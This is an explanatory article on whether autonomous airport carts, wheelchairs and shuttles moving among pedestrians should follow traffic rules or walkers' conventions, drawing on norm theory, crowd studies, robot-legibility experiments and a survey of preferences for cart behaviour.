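# Traffic rules or social conventions for autonomous vehicles moving through pedestrian crowds

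## What rules apply where vehicles and pedestrians share the same floor?

Low-speed autonomous vehicles are self-driving carts, shuttles and powered wheelchairs that move at roughly walking to cycling speed. Airports in Asia, Europe and North America now use or are testing them, mostly to carry passengers who would struggle to walk to the gate. On a road, lanes, signs and signals largely determine who goes where and who goes first. A terminal floor has hardly any of these, and people on foot fill most of it. The vehicle's programmers must therefore decide whether it should follow the formal rules of the road, the informal habits of pedestrians, or some ordered mixture of the two.

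*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "unstructured environment" for a place where no lane or sign separates vehicles from pedestrians and no official regulations cover how the vehicles should operate. For example, a driverless cart carrying a passenger along a concourse might come up behind four people walking abreast at half its speed. It could slow down and stay behind them, overtake on the left or right if there is a gap, or play a chime and wait for the group to open up. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues asked people about choices like these in an online survey.

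### Rule, convention, norm and moral requirement

A traffic rule is a formal, published rule for road users, such as keeping right or stopping at a crossing, and the law usually backs it. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, legal rules are distinctive because the state lays them down explicitly and they specify when they apply, whom they bind and what the penalty is. One example is the rule that Canadian drivers overtake on the left. Whether any such rule applies to a cart indoors is a separate legal question.

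A convention needs no author. The standard account comes from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. On this account a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold, and everyone knows that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
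3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in about the same way.
4. Each prefers that everyone conform, provided that nearly everyone does.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would prefer everyone to keep if nearly everyone kept that one instead.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Two walkers who meet head-on can pass each other equally well if both keep right or both keep left. The only reason to keep right is that people nearby already do.

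If the corridor narrows until only one person fits through at a time, both walkers still want to avoid a standoff, but each would rather the other gave way. Going first could be scored as 2, going second as 1 and a standoff as 0. This is called an impure coordination problem. The encyclopedia's example is a dropped telephone call, where each caller hopes the other will pay to ring back. For the cart, choosing a side to overtake on resembles the head-on meeting, while getting a group to open up resembles the narrow corridor, because the passenger gains time by inconveniencing the people who have to move.

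Social norms matter more than conventions where people's interests conflict. A social norm is an informal rule that people follow partly because others expect it and may disapprove of a breach. Bicchieri defines it using two kinds of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough other people comply, and normative expectations are beliefs that enough other people think one ought to comply and may punish those who don't. A social norm exists where people prefer to comply provided they hold both beliefs, while a convention needs only the empirical one. Passengers at a gate queue because others queue, but also because they know others would disapprove if they walked to the front.

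Conventions and social norms also differ in who is harmed by a breach. Someone who breaks a convention, such as by bowing where everyone else shakes hands, mostly embarrasses himself, whereas breaking a social norm harms others. This distinction is less clear for carts, because one that comes through on the unexpected side may bruise a walker's ankle. Even an arbitrary choice of side can therefore quickly acquire the force of a norm. Lewis expected this to happen to conventions in general, since people who rely on a regularity tend to reproach those who break it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in theory keep a convention without ever enforcing it.

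Moral requirements do not depend on what others do. Bicchieri's example is the norm against harming people without reason, and she notes that "everyone else did it" excuses breaking a social norm far more readily than breaking a moral one. Someone can also break a convention of etiquette without doing anything immoral.

A single manoeuvre can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the Toronto cart overtakes on the left but brushes past the last suitcase at full speed, it follows the traffic rule but breaks the social norm of leaving people some room. If a toddler falls in its path and it cannot stop in time, swerving to the right breaks the overtaking rule and may surprise everyone, but morality plainly requires it. Staying behind the group breaks no traffic rule, yet a person who walked at a stranger's heels for two hundred metres would seem rude or threatening. The chime is harder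 to classify, because "excuse me" is a courtesy between walkers but may sound more like an order when it comes from a quarter-ton machine.

Lewis defines conventions and Bicchieri defines norms through what people expect and prefer, and it would be a stretch to say that a cart expects or prefers anything. The cart can at most reproduce the outward pattern of behavior. The beliefs that make this pattern a convention or a norm belong to the people around the cart, who may not expect the same things of a vehicle as they do of each other.

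### Three models to copy

A designer can model the cart's behavior on the traffic code, human drivers, or human walkers. "Human-like" can mean imitating drivers or imitating walkers. In their survey of earlier work, Golchoubian and colleagues cite research on human-like driving, which can raise trust in autonomous vehicles, and on algorithms that mimic human walking so that a robot's path looks natural. A cart in a concourse would often behave differently depending on whether it imitated drivers or walkers.

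The traffic code is already written, but it presupposes a road. "Overtake on the left" works well enough on a concourse, but "stop at the crossing" can't be applied on a floor where people cross everywhere. The code also changes from country to country. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the equivalent rule would send the cart past the group on the right. Even on roads, the code is incomplete. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a lane change in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but doesn't describe how a driver should cooperate or compete with others to get a gap.

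Human drivers fill such gaps with informal habits, some of which break traffic rules. They exceed speed limits on highways, and an experienced driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left may cross a solid white line to pass it on the right. Wang and colleagues argue that such behaviour often makes drivers easier to read, and that a strictly legal vehicle can confuse people. For example, when an autonomous car waits the full three seconds at a stop sign, other drivers may wonder why it isn't moving. Wang and colleagues don't want autonomous vehicles to break traffic regulations, but they do want them to understand the norms that drivers follow. Their review covers interactions between vehicles but not with pedestrians, so it is weak evidence for any claim about a concourse.

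Terminal staff already drive passengers around in golf carts, and Golchoubian and colleagues note that these drivers need special training to judge things like speed and distance from pedestrians. If autonomous vehicles indoors are supposed to "drive like a good human driver", a trained cart driver is probably a better reference than a commuter on the road.

*How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes walkers negotiating by reading each other's body language, making eye contact and stepping aside for someone on crutches. Robots currently lack these ways of communicating. They can also carry much more kinetic energy. A 75-kilogram person at an ordinary walking pace has about 70 joules. A loaded cart of 500 kilograms (an assumed but plausible weight) at 9.5 miles per hour, the top speed in the golf-cart survey, has about 4,500, or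 roughly sixty times as much. Walkers can pass close to each other because a misjudgement usually does little harm. A cart that copied their gaps and timing could do much more harm if it misjudged.

### The vehicles and where they run

The passenger cart in the opening scene is close to a real product. Incheon International Airport, which serves Seoul, runs autonomous vehicles for up to four passengers at both ends of the third floor of Terminal 2. They operate five and a half hours a day, five days a week, and do not stop on the way. The Asia Business Daily's *Indoor Autonomous Shuttle 'Link' Navigates Airports* puts the fleet at ten. Trend Hunter's *Autonomous Indoor Shuttles* reports that the vehicles have been running on a "dedicated road" in the terminal since August 2025. If that is right, Incheon has solved part of the problem by giving the carts a lane, so its experience is weaker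 evidence of how a cart would fare in a crowd.

Autonomous wheelchairs are more widespread. In April 2026 their main supplier, WHILL (2026), counted 25 airports and other facilities using its service. In August WHILL announced its largest airport deployment so far, at Changi in Singapore, where up to 18 wheelchairs will run in the transit areas of Terminals 2 and 3 after a trial with ten. Staff send a chair to the arrival gate, and it takes the passenger to a lounge by itself. CNA's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous wheelchairs for transit passengers* (2026) reports about 2,300 requests for wheelchair assistance a day. Falconer's *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility* (2026) reports that Zurich is starting with a trial of only four.

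These chairs move at about walking pace, but that alone doesn't settle whether they should be treated as pedestrians. The World Economic Forum piece gives the answer "intuitively yes" to whether an automated wheelchair should have the same priority as a manual one when its passenger cannot steer it. But the chairs also travel empty, and AARP's *Robotic Airport Wheelchairs Make Getting to Your Gate a Breeze* describes one with nobody in it moving through a busy terminal in Miami. People who would gladly step aside for a disabled traveller have little reason to do so for an empty chair. The social norm is arguably different in the two cases, even for the same machine at the same speed on the same floor, but no traffic code distinguishes between them.

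Shuttles are larger and a little faster. The Hawaii Department of Transportation is testing autonomous shuttles at Honolulu's airport, according to the AASHTO Journal, a magazine of the American state highway departments. They hold 11 people, including an attendant, and travel at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). A self-driving bus in central Seoul runs on city streets at 20 to 25 km/h when traffic allows, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul begins self-driving shuttle service along Cheonggyecheon*.

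Delivery robots are small, carry parcels or food, and mostly keep to pavements at around walking pace. According to the World Economic Forum piece, they are usually expected to give way to people at all times except when they cross a road as a pedestrian would. Robotaxis, by contrast, are full-size cars that travel at the speed of ordinary traffic and must follow the traffic code throughout. They meet pedestrians mainly at crossings, at the kerb and in car parks. Evidence about robotaxis therefore concerns a heavier vehicle in places where people already expect cars.

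### Shared space and the concourse

Shared space falls between the ordinary road and the terminal floor. It is a street where designers have removed kerbs, markings and signals so that vehicles and pedestrians use the same surface. Its advocates, the best known of whom was the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, argue that drivers who can't rely on a green light or a painted line will slow down and look at the people around them. Critics, notably blind pedestrians, answer that people who cannot see can't make eye contact with drivers, and that those who use a cane need the kerb to tell where the cars are.

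Researchers sometimes apply the term "shared space" to malls and terminals too, which hides some differences. A shared space in the usual sense is a public street, where drivers hold licences and bring the habits of the road with them, and pedestrians know that cars may come. A concourse is indoors, and a vehicle there is an exception among people who are looking at departure boards, dragging luggage or steering children.

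The manager of a concourse can also change its rules overnight. Hoodline's *Robot Wheelchairs Roll Into Detroit's DTW Evans Terminal* (2026) reports that staff at Detroit's airport watch the autonomous wheelchairs remotely and adjust their routes and speed settings as conditions in the terminal change. No city can adjust the cars on a shared street this way. A manager could also paint a lane, post a notice or close a corridor to carts at rush hour. So although most terminals are currently "unstructured", their managers could change that.

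### What the two sides disagree about

The case for formal rules rests on predictability and accountability. If the operator publishes rules that its carts overtake on the left and stop for children, anyone can look up how a cart should behave, and after a collision an investigator can check whether it followed the rules. A convention has no text to check against, and nobody is responsible for amending it when it works badly.

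The case for conventions is that they fit what people around the vehicle already expect. A traveller from abroad will not have read the airport's cart policy and has perhaps a second to guess where the cart behind her is going. Defenders of conventions, too, can claim predictability, as Wang and colleagues do for drivers, because people can anticipate behaviour that matches local habit without looking anything up.

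Both sides therefore rely partly on an assumption about how pedestrians see the cart. If people see it as a slow, wide pedestrian, road rules will seem odd to them, and a cart that follows those rules may be hard to interpret. If they see it as a car indoors, they will expect it to behave like one, and the traffic rule will already be the convention. The golf-cart survey gives more support to the second view, at least where the cart meets a group.

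## Does it help a machine to copy the conventions of pedestrians?

If travellers see a cart as a slow, wide pedestrian, its designer could make it follow the conventions of people on foot. In this section, "human-like" means like a pedestrian, not like a driver. Pedestrians keep some distance from strangers, form lanes when two streams meet, favour one side in head-on encounters and go around people who are talking. These habits have different origins, and copying some of them helps a machine more than copying others.

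### What walkers do among themselves

Personal space, the area around the body that people expect strangers to stay out of, varies in size with the surroundings. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, filmed pedestrians from above at seven sites in Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and measured how close each pair of people came. People accepted smaller gaps at their sides in corridors than in open areas. The gap in front of the body hardly differed between countries in open areas, and was close to 2.5 metres in the American and Singaporean corridors. These are averages over all pairs who came within four metres of each other, so they partly reflect how much room people had, and a cart that treated 2.5 metres as a minimum would be unable to move in a crowd.

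Lanes form when two streams of people walk through each other. *Dense Crowd Dynamics and Pedestrian Trajectories* (2024) describes a case from the Fête des Lumières, a light festival in Lyon, where about 400 people walked one way and about 100 the other. The two directions separated into lanes, with a group of people standing between them. In another recording, a standing group forced the stream to go around it, creating two slow queues. A cart that stopped in the middle of a concourse would probably have the same effect.

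Such lanes, which researchers have observed since the 1960s, don't require any shared understanding. According to *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024), lifeless particles moving in opposite directions form them too, and even minimal models of bodies that repel each other reproduce them. Falling in behind someone going the same way saves a walker from dodging people coming the other way. A cart can get the same benefit by joining the stream that moves in its direction. In a sparse crowd there may be no stream to join, because stepping around people is often easier than following them.

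Convention affects which side each lane takes. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) tested forty volunteers in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux. The volunteers walked alone, then past a person standing in the middle, then towards another walker. The volunteers kept their speed and curved their path slightly if the other person was off to one side, but slowed down and had to pick a side if the person was straight ahead. They had a slight preference for the right when passing someone who stood still, and a much clearer one when both people were moving.

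The same researchers tracked 2,670 people on a Bordeaux shopping street, who formed two lanes by direction. Their computer model reproduced this lopsided pattern when they gave each simulated walker a very small bias to the right, which repeated encounters amplified.

### Walking around a conversation

Two people talking three metres apart leave a gap wide enough for a cart. Software that only looks for free floor would treat the gap as open, but most pedestrians avoid walking through it. *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) reports four field experiments on this behaviour, conducted with actors at the University of California, San Diego. The analysis covered 3,520 of the 4,911 participants observed, and most of those excluded had paths that never came near the actors.

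In the first experiment, two actors stood five or ten feet apart on busy campus paths. They talked or kept silent, and looked at each other or at their phones. When they looked at each other, the odds that a pedestrian would walk between them fell by about two-thirds. Talking halved the odds, but had no further effect when the actors were looking at each other. At five feet the odds were about a seventeenth of those at ten feet, though a narrower gap also leaves less room to walk through.

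The second experiment kept the actors ten feet apart and varied which way they faced. The odds of a pedestrian cutting between two people standing face to face were about one thirty-fourth of the odds for two people standing back to back. Pedestrians who were using their phones had about twice the odds of walking through. People may instead have been avoiding the actors' line of sight. To test this, the researchers put a single actor in front of an information sign or a large mural. Pedestrians were much less likely to pass between the actor and the sign when the actor was reading it than when the actor was looking at a phone. Where the actor looked made no clear difference in front of the mural, perhaps because a passer-by hardly blocks the view of something that big.

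The fourth experiment best separates the social barrier from the physical one. The researchers sent 99 students to look at a mural, supposedly for a memory test. On the way back, each student came to the entrance of an outdoor hallway, which was either empty or had two chairs or two women facing each other five feet apart. All 48 students who met the chairs or the empty entrance walked straight through, but only six of the 51 who met the women did.

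But in the second experiment, the odds that a pedestrian would walk between the actors were 2.77 times as high if another pedestrian had done so in the previous five seconds. Terwilliger and colleagues accounted for crowding and the rush between classes in this estimate. On one occasion, the first 22 people in a crowd walked around the actors, then three walked between them, and most of the people behind followed those three. The researchers did not arrange for anyone to go first, so part of the effect could come from people who independently judged that the actors were in the way.

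This is roughly what Bicchieri's account of social norms would predict, since three strangers walking through the gap are evidence that others don't follow the norm. It also makes the norm hard to program. A cart that never passes between people who are talking could end up waiting beside a gap while everyone else walks through. A cart that goes first might lead the people behind it to follow, but the experiments counted only people, and pedestrians may not follow a machine's example. All the data come from one campus, and the "conversations" were two actors following instructions.

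### Why either side will do

Two people who meet head-on are in a coordination game, in which each does best by making the choice that fits the other's. "Right" and "left" here mean each party's own right and left. Both score 1 if they pass successfully and 0 if they block each other's way.

| | Walker keeps right | Walker keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Machine keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

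The machine's best choice therefore depends entirely on what the walker is likely to do. If 80% of walkers keep right, a machine that always keeps right matches 80% of them before anyone adjusts. A machine that picks a side at random matches 50%, whatever the walkers' habits.

If 80% of pedestrians keep right, a machine that imitated them exactly would block more people than one that always kept right. It would keep right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time, so it would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the people it met, while the always-right machine would match 80%. A designer who trains a cart on recordings of pedestrians, hoping it will learn to follow their convention, could instead get one that copies how often they break it.

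Copying the convention helps a machine more if more pedestrians follow it. In *Go left or right?*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019) had people start from points around a circle and walk to the opposite side, so their paths all conflicted in the middle. Around 70% preferred the right, so a machine that always kept right would match most people's preference about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if it picked a side at random. Handedness, gender and height made no significant difference. Most people chose a side at the very beginning, and those who chose the majority's side tended to move more efficiently.

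The advantage can be much smaller. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) reports that 53% to 63% of 32 people in a Japanese corridor turned left to get around an obstacle, across four versions of the test. Even the highest share, 20 of 32, is one that random choice would match or exceed about one time in ten. However, these people were avoiding an object, and the Bordeaux results suggest that the preference is stronger between two moving people.

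A convention such as keeping to one side can arise by chance. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) explains that if slightly more people happen to go right, going right works slightly more often, so people repeat it and the majority grows. Since nothing favors either side at the start, different regions can settle on different sides.

These percentages don't account for how people react when they see the machine coming. If 90% of walkers can tell in time which side the machine is taking and adjust, the always-right machine gets past 98% of people and the random one gets past 95%, so the convention adds only three percentage points instead of thirty. If more than 60% of people can read a random machine and adjust, it does better than an always-right machine that nobody can read. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests that legibility,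 meaning how early and clearly a machine's movement shows what it is about to do, could matter more than the choice of side.

### A robot on the wrong side

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, ran an experiment that bears directly on this. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Forty-five people, aged 22 on average, walked back and forth along it to put stickers on an easel at each end. On every crossing they met a small wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, coming the other way at 0.33 metres per second. Each participant took part in five trials, and the robot used a different steering program in each:

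- The no-signal program avoided collisions but did nothing to show where the robot would pass.
- The destination program made it obvious which end of the hallway the robot was heading for, which in practice meant driving straight down the middle.
- The random-side program steered early towards one side, which the researchers had assigned at random.
- The adaptive program predicted which side the person would take and steered to fit.
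- The "social momentum" program detected which way the two were starting to pass each other and exaggerated it.

The researchers measured how abruptly people changed speed and asked them to rate the robot. In a later analysis, they calculated how early each encounter was settled. They projected the person and the robot forward at their current speeds and directions, and counted the encounter as settled once the predicted gap between their centres never again fell below 0.8 metres. They then measured how long before the closest approach this happened. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

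| Steering program | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Adaptive | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

In 69% of all encounters, the two passed on the same side, so there was clearly a side convention. The figure was 81% with the destination program, 76% with the no-signal program and only 51% with the random-side program. Yet encounters with the random-side program were settled about a second earlier, and people changed speed less abruptly. If passing on the customary side were what made encounters go smoothly, these encounters should have been settled later, with more abrupt changes of speed.

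This is weaker evidence against conventions than it looks. The destination and no-signal robots didn't follow the convention, because they chose no side. The person had to choose, and usually took the customary side, but late. The random-side robot's 51% is about what we would expect if people nearly always gave way to its choice. No robot in the experiment always steered early to the customary side. By the arithmetic above, such a robot should do better than the random one, since fewer people would have to change their plans.

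The two programs that did best overall came close to this. They responded to the person's movement, so any habit the person had could determine the side. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of clear signals from that of accommodating people in these programs.

People also didn't rate the random-side robot as significantly more competent than the no-signal or destination robots. Some complained that the random-side robot didn't adapt to how they walked. Participants reported no clear difference between the five programs in how quickly they could tell where the robot was going. The evidence for early signals therefore comes only from how people moved.

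A second study repeated three of the programs with 45 new participants, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. Encounters still settled earlier with the social-momentum and adaptive programs (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach) than with no signal (0.81 seconds), but participants' ratings no longer differed between the programs. The earlier settling is encouraging for terminals, where many people are looking at a screen, but this study did not test the random-side program.

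In both studies, one person met one slow robot in a scripted task, and most of the participants were young people from a university. A concourse would add crossing paths, groups, luggage and people who have never seen such a machine.

### Can lights do the job of movement?

A vehicle can also show its next move with an external display, such as lights, text or a path projected on the floor. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, tested a projection of the vehicle's path over the next three seconds, which is a strip about eight metres long at the vehicle's top speed of 10 km/h. Eighteen people, sixteen of them women, walked through a virtual-reality copy of a shared space on a Sydney campus. The three test conditions were several vehicles without the projection, several vehicles with it, and a single vehicle with it.

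Participants among several vehicles felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and reported less mental effort when the projection was on. It worked less well for changes of speed, and seven people had trouble telling when a vehicle was slowing down or stopping. Following several projections at once also took more effort than following one.

Eight participants said that pedestrians should have priority in such a place, and felt that the projected path invaded their space. The path shows where the vehicle is going, but it also looks as if the vehicle is claiming that part of the floor. Six others thought that neither side had absolute priority and saw letting the vehicle pass as a courtesy. People can therefore find the same projection helpful or intrusive, depending on which norm they think applies.

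The projection shows people where the vehicle will pass, which is the kind of information that helped in the hallway. But Yue and colleagues compared it only with no display, and didn't test a vehicle that steered more clearly. They also relied on what people reported rather than on how they moved. So the study can't show whether a projection adds anything to good steering.

Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, studied how people interpret a passenger pod's lights, also in a virtual-reality version of a Sydney shared space. The pod approached each of 25 participants at 2 metres per second and stopped about 2 metres away. A light band pulsed on its front in all four conditions. Three of the conditions each added another effect: the pod's whole body glowed, waves of light spread on the ground around it, or the paving tiles lit up as it rolled over them.

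The researchers had told participants three times, twice by email and once in person, that the flashing band meant the vehicle would stop and give way. Even so, eight of the 25 thought the glow meant they should move. Several thought of ambulances or police cars. On average, participants felt less safe with the glow than with the light band alone. The lit tiles were the most popular design, and twelve people ranked them first. But some participants thought the tiles showed the vehicle's planned route, when they lit up only as the vehicle passed over them. On a real concourse, someone who made that mistake could stand just ahead of the lights and think they were safe.

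The pod moved the same way in all four conditions, so Wang and colleagues compared displays with each other, not with movement. Their results show that people sometimes misread a light, even after instruction. Steering is harder to misread, because a vehicle that has moved to one side has already begun to do what it is signalling. But small changes of course are hard to see at walking pace, so a projected path could help. It seems safest to use a display to reinforce what the movement already shows.

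### How far the conventions travel

The recordings by Marpally and colleagues belong to a larger dataset, collected at eight sites in five countries, with 43.5 hours of overhead pedestrian tracking and 29 hours of data from robots moving among people. Pedestrians in Germany and the United States passed on the right, often overwhelmingly. At the Japanese and Singaporean sites they tended to keep left, but less strongly, especially in narrow corridors. In the denser Asian crowds people followed each other closely and formed lanes, so more of their close encounters were with someone directly ahead or behind.

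In all of these countries, pedestrians preferred to walk on the same side that people drive on. But Moussaïd and colleagues argue that driving doesn't directly determine the walking side, and point to parts of Britain where pedestrians keep right although cars keep left. The newer dataset can't settle this because it has no British site, nor any other where walkers and drivers clearly keep to different sides.

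In an international terminal, the crowd also brings habits from many countries. Suppose that 60% of travellers come from places where 80% of people keep right, and 40% from places where 80% keep left. If they all keep their habits from home, only 56% of the crowd keeps right, and a cart that follows the majority does barely better than one that picks a side at random. Travellers may adopt the habits of the people around them. But the weaker the shared habit, the more the cart has to rely on making its own movement clear.

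The robots in the dataset also differed, though it's harder to draw conclusions from that. The robot in Singapore had four legs and was about 40 centimetres tall, while the one in Spain had wheels and was 1.33 metres tall. Human operators steered both and could make them say "Excuse me", "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here". They used "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of crowds with the small robot, which fits the idea that people overlook a machine at knee height.

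In Japan, operators walked along holding a suitcase-shaped robot and spoke for it themselves, so pedestrians were mainly responding to a person with a suitcase. The operators said "Excuse me" much less often, sometimes when they cut through the empty space between people who were interacting, the barrier measured in the San Diego experiments. Each site used only one type of robot, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the robot and how much from the country or the building. The choice of phrases also shows only what the operators thought was needed.

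### From a small robot to a loaded cart

Whatever the cart weighs, a cart and a walker meeting head-on still need to end up on matching sides, and the walker still needs to know early which side the cart is taking. A cart that comes up to a conversation also interrupts it, and more than a person would.

The distances and timings used for the hallway robot don't apply to a golf cart. The robot weighs roughly 25 kilograms, so at its test speed it had little more than one joule of kinetic energy, compared with about 4,500 for a loaded golf cart at full speed. An encounter counted as settled once the predicted distance between the centres of the robot and the pedestrian stayed above 0.8 metres. If a cart is 1.2 metres wide, its side is 0.6 metres from its centre, and a walker's shoulder takes up the remaining 0.2 metres, leaving no space between them. A designer would have to measure from the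 edge of the cart and add a margin for its speed.

A faster cart must also commit from farther away. The random-side robot's encounters were settled 1.22 seconds before the closest approach, when the robot and the walker were less than two metres apart. To give a walker the same time, a cart moving at 10 miles per hour would have to settle the encounter nearly seven metres away and start steering before that.

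People in the hallway also did most of the avoiding, with even the most active program accounting for only 23% of it. Avoiding the robot was easy enough for participants, who walked more than three times as fast as it did and had little to fear from it. A fast, wide cart is harder to dodge, and a pedestrian with a walking frame or a pushchair may not be able to dodge it at all, so the cart would have to do a larger share of the avoiding.

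Adapting to each person is also harder for a cart. A small robot can wait to see which way someone leans and then change course. A cart with car-like steering needs several metres to shift sideways, and if it swerves one way and then the other, people can no longer tell where it will pass. It therefore has to choose a side before it has seen much of the walker's movement, so a good guess about local habit matters more. The guess is easy in Bonn or Ann Arbor, because walkers and drivers both keep right. At Heathrow, drivers keep left but walkers may tend to keep right, so the operator would first have to find out which habit people apply to a cart.

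## What do people say a cart in a terminal or mall should do?

Golchoubian and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, asked 131 people in the United States and Canada which habits they apply to a cart. They recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped 15 who failed an attention check. The remaining 116 were aged 18 to 74. About half, chosen at random, imagined being a pedestrian near an autonomous golf cart, and the others imagined riding on it.

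All participants saw photographs of golf carts indoors and read that the cart in question was electric, with a top speed of 9.5 miles per hour. They then looked at nine overhead sketches of the cart meeting one or more pedestrians. For six sketches, they rated how safe they would feel with each of the cart's possible actions. For the other three, they ticked every action they liked.

The safety ratings came from Godspeed, a standard questionnaire in robotics research. On its three safety items, people rate how anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, and surprised or unsurprised they feel. These items measure mood more than judgement about the risk of injury. Because surprise lowers the score, familiar behaviour tends to score higher than unfamiliar behaviour that is just as safe.

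### Which side to take, and when to stay behind

Before they saw the sketches, participants answered two questions about walking. They strongly preferred to pass another person on the right, but had no clear preference about which side to overtake on.

With a cart and a single pedestrian, even the preference for the right mostly disappeared. Participants in the pedestrian role rated the cart's options about equally, whether it approached from behind or head-on. Passengers felt safer passing on the right than waiting for the pedestrian to clear the path, but did not clearly favour right over left.

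In a crowded corridor where everyone walked the same way, the answers changed, and pedestrians preferred the cart on the left rather than on the right or in the middle. Passengers also rejected the middle, but had no significant preference between the sides. Participants explaining their choice mentioned the traffic rule that faster vehicles keep left, or overtake on the left, 37 times, and the rule that vehicles keep right seven times.

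Where people walked in both directions, both groups strongly preferred that the cart follow the people walking in its direction. Participants had about equally low preferences for the three alternatives, which were to open a passage through the crowd on the left, on the right or down the middle.

In another sketch, the cart was behind a crowd moving in one direction and could either follow or ask for a way through. Participants felt less safe when the cart asked than when it followed. Passengers also considered asking more dangerous and less appropriate, and it made them trust the cart less. Neither group had expected a cart to ask, so surprise may partly explain the low safety score.

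Pedestrians objected less to being asked to move. Apart from finding the request unexpected, they did not rate it significantly worse than being followed on any of the additional questions, including danger, comfort and trust. This may be because they didn't much like being followed either. They felt less safe than passengers did with both options.

### Stopping, swerving and signalling

The other sketches showed a pedestrian crossing the cart's path, the cart making a turn, and a child in the way. Multiplying each test statistic by its standard error gives the approximate gap in safety ratings, on items normally rated from 1 to 5. Where the two roles differed, the gap may apply to only one role.

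| Encounter | Felt safer | Felt less safe | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Stopping | Swerving without slowing | 1.8 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Slowing down | Swerving without slowing | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Going first with a signal | Going first without one | 0.75 |
| Cart turning | Flashing lights | Movement alone | 1.5 |
| Cart turning | Path projected on the floor | Movement alone | 0.9 |
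| Child in the way | Stopping | Slowing and swerving | 1.4 |
| One-way crowd ahead | Following | Asking for a way through | 0.6 |

By this measure, stopping for someone who crosses the cart's path matters about three times as much as following a crowd instead of asking it to move aside. A designer who had to choose would do better to get stopping right first.

Passengers felt safer with flashing lights than with a projected path, while pedestrians had no clear preference between them. The gain from projection agrees with the virtual-reality results of Yue and colleagues. But "movement alone" was bound to do badly, because a drawing of a turning cart can't show it slowing or its front wheels starting to turn.

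### Passengers would wait, pedestrians would move

People in the passenger role and people in the pedestrian role differed most over a sketch of the cart stuck behind one pedestrian. People coming the other way filled the space on the pedestrian's left, and a row of pylons stood on the right. Those in the passenger role wanted the cart to stay behind until it could overtake. Most of those in the pedestrian role would have cleared its path, usually by moving right, towards the pylons.

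Passengers mostly explained that waiting was the safest option (22 mentions) and that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way (11). Some said the pedestrian might not have noticed the cart (six). Pedestrians wrote that being followed made them uncomfortable or anxious (seven mentions), that they might get hit (six) and that a faster vehicle should be able to overtake (seven). Hardly anyone based their answer on right of way, which pedestrians gave to the cart in only two mentions and passengers gave to pedestrians in only three.

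Golchoubian and colleagues asked pedestrians how they themselves would react, and asked passengers what they expected of the cart and the people around it. The different answers therefore don't show that the two groups disagree about what the cart should do, since someone can step aside for a cart and still think that it should have kept its distance.

The two answers are compatible. The cart stays behind the person in front, as its passengers wish, until that person grows uneasy and moves. The cart then gets through without any request to move, and its passengers may believe that nobody was inconvenienced. An operator who measured acceptance by how often people step aside would be including some people who were afraid of being hit.

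At the end of the survey, participants were generally more worried about a cart approaching from behind than from the front or the side. Their two most common concerns were children and not hearing the cart come. A cart that stayed farther back, say five metres, and had an audible motor might therefore avoid much of the problem, but the sketches couldn't show distance or sound.

Waiting also had no consequences in the sketches. A cart would take about a minute and a half to cover 400 metres of concourse at its top speed, but about five minutes if it followed people at an ordinary walking pace, so a passenger with a tight connection might be less willing to wait.

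### Sorting the five norms

Golchoubian and colleagues used these answers to suggest five tentative norms for navigation software. The middle column of this table shows where each norm comes from.

| Tentative norm | Where it comes from | Main support in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the left and pass on the right when dealing with a crowd | Traffic rule, though walkers also pass on the right | Pedestrians preferred the cart on the left of a one-way crowd |
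| Keep the cart's path as separate from pedestrians as possible | Caution | Both groups rejected the middle of the corridor |
| Signal intentions with sound and light | Traffic rule for turn signals, otherwise caution | Signals raised the ratings for turning and for going first |
| Change speed instead of swerving | Caution | Slowing and stopping beat swerving when someone crossed |
| Stop completely for a child who is running about | Caution | Stopping beat swerving, and seemed more intelligent |

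Only the first is mainly a traffic rule, and the evidence for half of it is weak. The sketch that clearly showed a head-on meeting had only one pedestrian in it, and participants in the pedestrian role had no significant preference for either side. Support for "pass on the right" in a crowd therefore comes largely from what participants said about walking, and from the few who thought the cart should keep right in the corridor.

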